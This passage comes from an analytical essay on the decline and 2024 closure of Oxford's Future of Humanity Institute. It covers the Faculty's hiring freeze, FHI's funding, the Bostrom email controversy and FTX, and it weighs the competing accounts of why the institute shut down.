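On the forum, one reader asked why relations needed managing, given that FHI brought Oxford both money and prestige. Cotton-Barratt replied that FHI had at first relied on Oxford's prestige, but would in the long run add more than it had taken. This seems to describe the difficulty well, since the Faculty had to do the paperwork straight away, while the added prestige might arrive decades later and many philosophers might not value it. One participant in *FHI has shut down yesterday* sympathised with Oxford, arguing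 that some of FHI's later output, such as a proposal for a national biosecurity institute, was closer to activism than research. Another answered that social scientists publish policy recommendations all the time, which is true, though they don't usually work in philosophy departments.

FHI and the Faculty also hired differently. Bostrom caricatured the Faculty as appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and then, forty years later, appointing someone else to replace them. FHI wanted to recruit quickly for topics that might not exist in five years. It ended up larger than the Faculty, with far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

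FHI's funding grew even faster than its staff. The grants and gifts that Sandberg lists for the years up to 2016 total about £4.4 million, or about £400,000 a year, with £2.5 million from the Martin School, £0.9 million from Amlin and just under £1 million from private donors. FHI's real income was higher, because this total leaves out an EU project, $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015, and €2 million from the European Research Council. Even so, Open Philanthropy's grant of £13.3 million in 2018 was about three times the listed total, and probably more than FHI had raised in its first eleven years.

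FHI never spent a large part of its earlier Open Philanthropy grant. Sandberg gives two reasons: the Faculty had limited administrative capacity for hiring, and it then imposed the freeze. The first is a significant concession from FHI's own historian, because it means the Faculty was struggling to process FHI's appointments before it decided to stop them. Since FHI had unspent money, the ban on fundraising probably did less damage than the ban on hiring. Sandberg doesn't say how much was left, but one anonymous forum user estimated that FHI still had at least £10 million in 2020. In April 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended another large grant, for the programme for young researchers that Cotton-Barratt had led, but the programme still couldn't take anyone on.

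This explanation doesn't account for the timing. FHI and the Faculty already had different values in 2005 and coexisted for fifteen years, so something must have made the difference harder to tolerate. Staff date the worsening to Timpson's arrival as chair in 2018. But the Faculty's workload also suddenly increased that year, with the £13.3 million grant, the programme for young researchers and a new scholarship scheme for doctoral students. The staff's testimony isn't enough to separate the effects of the new chair from those of the extra work.

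### Does "Astronomical Waste" explain FHI's impatience?

Ough connects FHI's hatred of delay to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". The paper opens by describing stars shining on empty rooms and energy disappearing into black holes, energy that a future civilisation could have used to support worthwhile lives. Ough infers that anyone who accepts this could regard inefficiency as a profound wrong, a claim he makes without the "could" in the chapter.

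But the paper goes on to argue that speed matters very little compared with safety. Suppose that a spacefaring civilisation could last for $T$ years and that each year would be about equally valuable. A delay of $d$ years then loses a fraction $d/T$ of the total. Raising the chance that the civilisation ever exists by $p$ gains a fraction $p$ of the total. The two balance when

$$d = pT$$

If $T$ is a billion years and $p$ is one percentage point, $d$ is ten million years. Bostrom similarly says that for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Sandberg uses the paper as an example of a method FHI liked, which was to compare two quantities so different in size that even great uncertainty about both doesn't change the conclusion.

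On this argument, FHI had no reason to mind delay in itself, but it did have reason to mind delays to work that had to be ready before some danger arrived, which is what worried Kulveit. By the same reasoning, though, an institute that believed it was reducing existential risk should have cared a great deal about its own survival, and monthly meetings with an administrator would have been an easy way to improve the odds. Ough doesn't quote anyone at FHI who gave the paper as a reason for being impatient, and having to send 308 emails about a small grant is enough to annoy people without it.

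### Two institutes for comparison

FHI's AI governance team was its largest team when it left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions and has done very well since. This is good evidence that the restrictions were a serious handicap, but weaker evidence of who was to blame, because the team also left Bostrom's management at the same time. Any team that wanted to grow had to leave while the freeze was in force, whoever had caused it.

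The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a better comparison. It opened in the same Faculty in 2018 with a seed grant of £2 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, and it later used the same offices as FHI. Its subjects overlapped with FHI's and included longtermism, existential risk and the moral status of digital minds. Ough notes in a footnote that GPI had survived the Faculty's bureaucracy, and describes it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible".

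One forum user suggested that FHI's hiring freeze was just part of a general halt at Oxford during the pandemic, and that GPI avoided it by having an outside foundation employ people. The researcher who joined FHI in October 2021 disputed both claims, saying that the freeze applied specifically to FHI, that GPI kept recruiting long after FHI had to stop, and that as far as he knew, most or all of GPI's staff were university employees. He is only one witness and says he knew little about what happened at higher levels, but unlike most of the others in the discussion, he had worked at FHI.

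If he is right, the Faculty wasn't simply hostile to effective altruism or to research about the far future. That counts against a former Centre for Effective Altruism employee's suspicion that the university held a grudge against the movement. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) produced what the Faculty valued. *History of GPI*, published by the institute, lists papers by its staff in Ethics, Noûs, The Journal of Philosophy and other leading journals. GPI was also younger than FHI, had a different director and started on a grant much smaller than the £13.3 million that FHI received in the same year. Any of these differences could explain why GPI was allowed to hire, and so could a personal dislike of Bostrom.

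However, GPI closed at the end of July 2025, the same year that Ough repeated his remark about it in the 2025 chapter. No reason appears in GPI's own history, or in the replies when barkbellowroar raised the closure on the Effective Altruism Forum in *barkbellowroar's quick takes*. The closure doesn't show that the Faculty wore GPI down in the same way, since an institute can also close because its money runs out or its leaders want to do something else. But GPI, which lasted about seven and a half years, is no longer proof that an institute of this kind could last in the Faculty. FHI lasted more than twice as long, despite its quarrels.

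## The last years and the decision to close

The freeze damaged FHI much more than it would have damaged an ordinary department, because FHI's contracts were short. If FHI kept extending about 30% of its contracts and replaced nobody, a staff of 40 would shrink to about 12 after one round of renewals. The actual decline was less regular, because FHI negotiated some exceptions and the AI governance team left in 2021. According to Ough, FHI was back to its 2017 size by June 2022.

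### Trajan House and the hope of FTX money

During the pandemic FHI moved to Trajan House, an office building on the outskirts of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities. The building had a nap room, which university employees were not allowed to use. It overlooked a graveyard, so Bostrom called it "Corpsewatch Manor". FHI's rooms were full of unopened boxes for months, and senior staff came in less often.

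Singh, who sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. The Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours, and the seminars dwindled. Hammond told Ough that FHI seemed to be "dying a slow death". But it was still doing research in these years, including, by Sandberg's account, a new programme on whether AI systems might be sentient and what would follow if they were.

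In the summer of 2022, many people at Trajan House were travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give away huge sums to longtermist causes. Hammond remembers the mood as buoyant. Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and his fraud damaged the reputation of effective altruists generally.

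It isn't clear how Bankman-Fried's money would have helped FHI. The institute couldn't freely raise funds or hire people, and it already had a large grant that it couldn't spend. A rich new donor would have been much more useful to an FHI outside Oxford, but Ough doesn't make that connection, and he records no grant from Bankman-Fried to FHI. The collapse of FTX probably hurt FHI's reputation and morale more than its finances.

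### The 1996 email

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, joined a discussion of offensive communication on the Extropians' mailing list. As an example, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he didn't dislike Black people or think it fair to treat them badly, but that most people would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to illustrate how it would sound to them. He was arguing that such bluntness might not work well on people outside the list.

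Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, came across the email in 2022 and asked the other people in the thread, and Sandberg, whether it was genuine. Sandberg apparently warned Bostrom, who published the email himself on 9 January 2023. In an accompanying statement, *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom repudiated the email, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal education, nutrition and healthcare sometimes lead to differences in cognitive capacity, and left it to people with more expertise to debate whether genes also play a part. He said he did not support eugenics in the usual sense of the word, though he favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening and some enhancements.

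Many readers thought this made things worse. Bostrom rejected the slur but never said outright that the claim about intelligence was false. In *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Banu (2023) found the apology defensive because it dwelt on the email's age, what others had written on the list, and Bostrom's fear of a smear campaign. Banu also objected to discussing race and intelligence without acknowledging the history of such ideas, which includes about 60,000 sterilisations under American eugenics programmes.

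A Nigerian commenter living in Britain replied that the apology had slightly raised their opinion of Bostrom, because he hadn't pretended to hold a more acceptable view. Another commenter asked whether one man's sense of integrity was worth the hurt to Black people in the movement. Both seem to have understood Bostrom as declining to rule out a genetic explanation, but to have disagreed about whether he should have said so.

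Some of FHI's staff disapproved too, and one alumnus told Ough the apology was "insensitive". Jonas Sandbrink, FHI's last full-time biosecurity researcher, resigned, citing Bostrom's careless attitude to social justice and basic decency. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which was in the same building, condemned Bostrom's words. A former member of staff complained that Bostrom had evidently not had the statement vetted, and that this was poor judgement for the head of an institute, whatever the statement said.

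In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres argues that longtermism is "eugenics on steroids" and that the email matters mainly as background to what Bostrom wrote later. His 2002 paper on existential risk includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children and gradually make the species less intelligent. A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg repeats that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many societies. One of the papers it cites for this compares the test scores of Black and white people. Torres finds it hard not to conclude that Bostrom still believes what he wrote in 1996.

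I would not go that far on this evidence. 

The passages show a long-standing interest in inherited intelligence, and the word "dysgenic" has an ugly history. But the 2002 passage doesn't mention race, and Torres stops quoting it before Bostrom notes that IQ scores had been rising and that genetic change is too slow to matter much. Torres also treats Bostrom's refusal to give an opinion about genes as evidence of his opinion.

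Oxford quickly told the student newspaper that it was investigating, but in the same statement it condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible" (Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* has the full text). On 13 January the Faculty's board said it did not moderate its members' opinions but rejected both Bostrom's views and his language. Ough quotes neither statement, although the second is a rare public comment on Bostrom from the Faculty. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a Black student, told the paper that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students, but FHI's staff had roughly the opposite impression.

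The university suspended Bostrom during the investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. His staff wanted to know what their own situation was, but Ough heard that the university refused to discuss it with them because it was a matter for the director.

On 10 August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it thought his apology sincere. The wording comes from an excerpt that Bostrom added to the apology on his website. He returned to work, but FHI had lost much of the year and had little time left.

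### Plans to rescue the institute

FHI's senior staff considered several solutions to its problems, though Ough doesn't say when. One was for Bostrom to keep directing the research while a chief executive took over management. This would have addressed much of what Cotton-Barratt had complained about in his resignation letter. Ough doesn't explain why it wasn't adopted. Recruiting someone from outside would presumably have needed an exception to the hiring freeze, and FHI would still have been under the Faculty's control.

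Staff also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, which are largely self-governing, but Ough again doesn't say why this failed. They didn't leave Oxford altogether because they valued their association with the university. That was understandable, though the AI governance team had already shown that a group could leave and do well. Bankman-Fried's downfall can't have made independence look any safer.

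The last plan was to transfer FHI to the Faculty of Physics, and talks took place. FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the move, but Ough offers no document or witness to confirm this. Physics may simply not have wanted an institute with a long record of administrative disputes.

### Did scandal cause the closure?

Ough's account jumps from Bostrom's return in August 2023 to a day in March 2024, when a university IT worker interrupted Hammond at his desk and told him that FHI was closing and he would have to give his computer back. It leaves out an important step in late 2023, when, according to the closing statement on FHI's website, the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Sandberg says the Faculty "announced" the decision then.

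If so, at least some people at FHI knew months earlier that it would close. Hammond may not have been among them, or he may have known about the contracts but not the closing date. His story is good evidence that the university communicated badly, but it makes the closure look more sudden than it was.

The freeze began in 2020, before FTX collapsed and before Torres found the email, so neither scandal can explain it. The decision about contracts came after both, only a few months after the investigation ended, so the scandals could have influenced it.

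Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for closing FHI was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage it. He said that when he asked whether the email was a factor, the university said no. Oxford has not contradicted his account. But the denial is weak evidence. Oxford had just cleared Bostrom over the email and would have found it awkward to close his institute because of it, so it would probably have said no either way.

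The stated reason is believable but incomplete. The Faculty had struggled to administer FHI when it was growing, and had been lending it an administrator since 2022. But FHI was now much smaller and should have been easier to manage. Money was probably not the problem, since FHI left much of its Open Philanthropy grant unspent. Perhaps the Faculty no longer thought FHI was worth the trouble. If so, the email could easily have contributed without anyone citing it.

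There is less reason to blame FTX for the closure. The Global Priorities Institute, in the same Faculty, was at least as exposed to the scandal as FHI because it employed William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism and a friend of Bankman-Fried. But it stayed open until July 2025.

Without the email, FHI would probably still have closed or dwindled to almost nothing, since the freeze was already shrinking it. The email may have brought the end forward, because it took Bostrom away when FHI most needed a negotiator and gave potential allies in Oxford a reason to keep their distance.

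The university's public statements don't settle why FHI closed. Ough says the university sent him the same statement it had released at the time of the closure, which attributed the decision to a regular review of how best to organise research. But in the statement included in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, the university calls the decision "difficult", thanks the research team and gives no reason.

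Press reports add little independent evidence. Cherwell describes both scandals alongside the closure but doesn't show that they caused it, and its headline describes the institute with a phrase Torres had used about longtermism. 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down* explains the closure by quoting FHI's statement, while Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* draws on the statement and Sandberg's report. In the 2025 chapter, Ough complains that the Guardian made too much of a single donation from Musk by calling Bostrom "Elon Musk-backed" in its headline, and that it revisited effective altruism's scandals. The Oxford Times headline also mentions Musk.

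FHI's own accounts have the opposite fault. Neither the closing statement nor Sandberg's history of the final years mentions FTX, the email or Bostrom's suspension. Both attribute the institute's decline to the Faculty's bureaucracy and restrictions.

### After the closure

Bostrom was working on a book in an Alpine chalet when FHI closed. He told Ough the news was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let the institute "bleed out". In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg describes handing in his laptop as losing part of his extended mind. He also compares Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

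Ord organised a wake at a pub, the Holly Bush, and gave the eulogy. He called FHI's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause. This may overstate the other causes a little, since a permanent hiring ban would have been enough to close an institute that ran on short contracts. Ord also said that perhaps nothing would replace FHI, and that perhaps this was all right.

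Most of the senior researchers carried on with similar work. When the essay came out in November 2024, Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School. By 2025 he and Moorhouse were at Forethought, which also employs MacAskill. Forethought is an Oxford nonprofit, independent of the university, that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Drexler continued to work on AI governance and strategy. Stuart Armstrong, who had left before the institute closed, co-founded a start-up that is trying to build safe AI. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm. He put aside *Grand Futures*, his enormous book on the physical limits of civilisation, while he finished another book about human autonomy and AI.

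According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, his Oxford professorship also ended in 2024. He told Ough that he had had enough of academia and was enjoying being "a free man". He planned to keep working on the same questions, but in projects shorter than books, because he thought advanced AI was coming soon.

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, promising a community for "big-picture thinking" about how AI could enhance human flourishing. Ough assumes that the university designed it to replace FHI, though with entirely new staff and much more deference to classical philosophy. The timing and language give this some support, but he cites no one involved in setting up the lab, and many universities were starting AI centres in 2024. The lab's remit, as Ough quotes it, is also narrower than FHI's, which included pandemics and alien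 life. Still, the Faculty evidently had room for a new institute soon after the university had said it lacked the capacity to run the old one. The stated reason may still have been true, since a small new lab may need far less administration than FHI did, but the announcement suggests that the Faculty had some choice about how to use its capacity.
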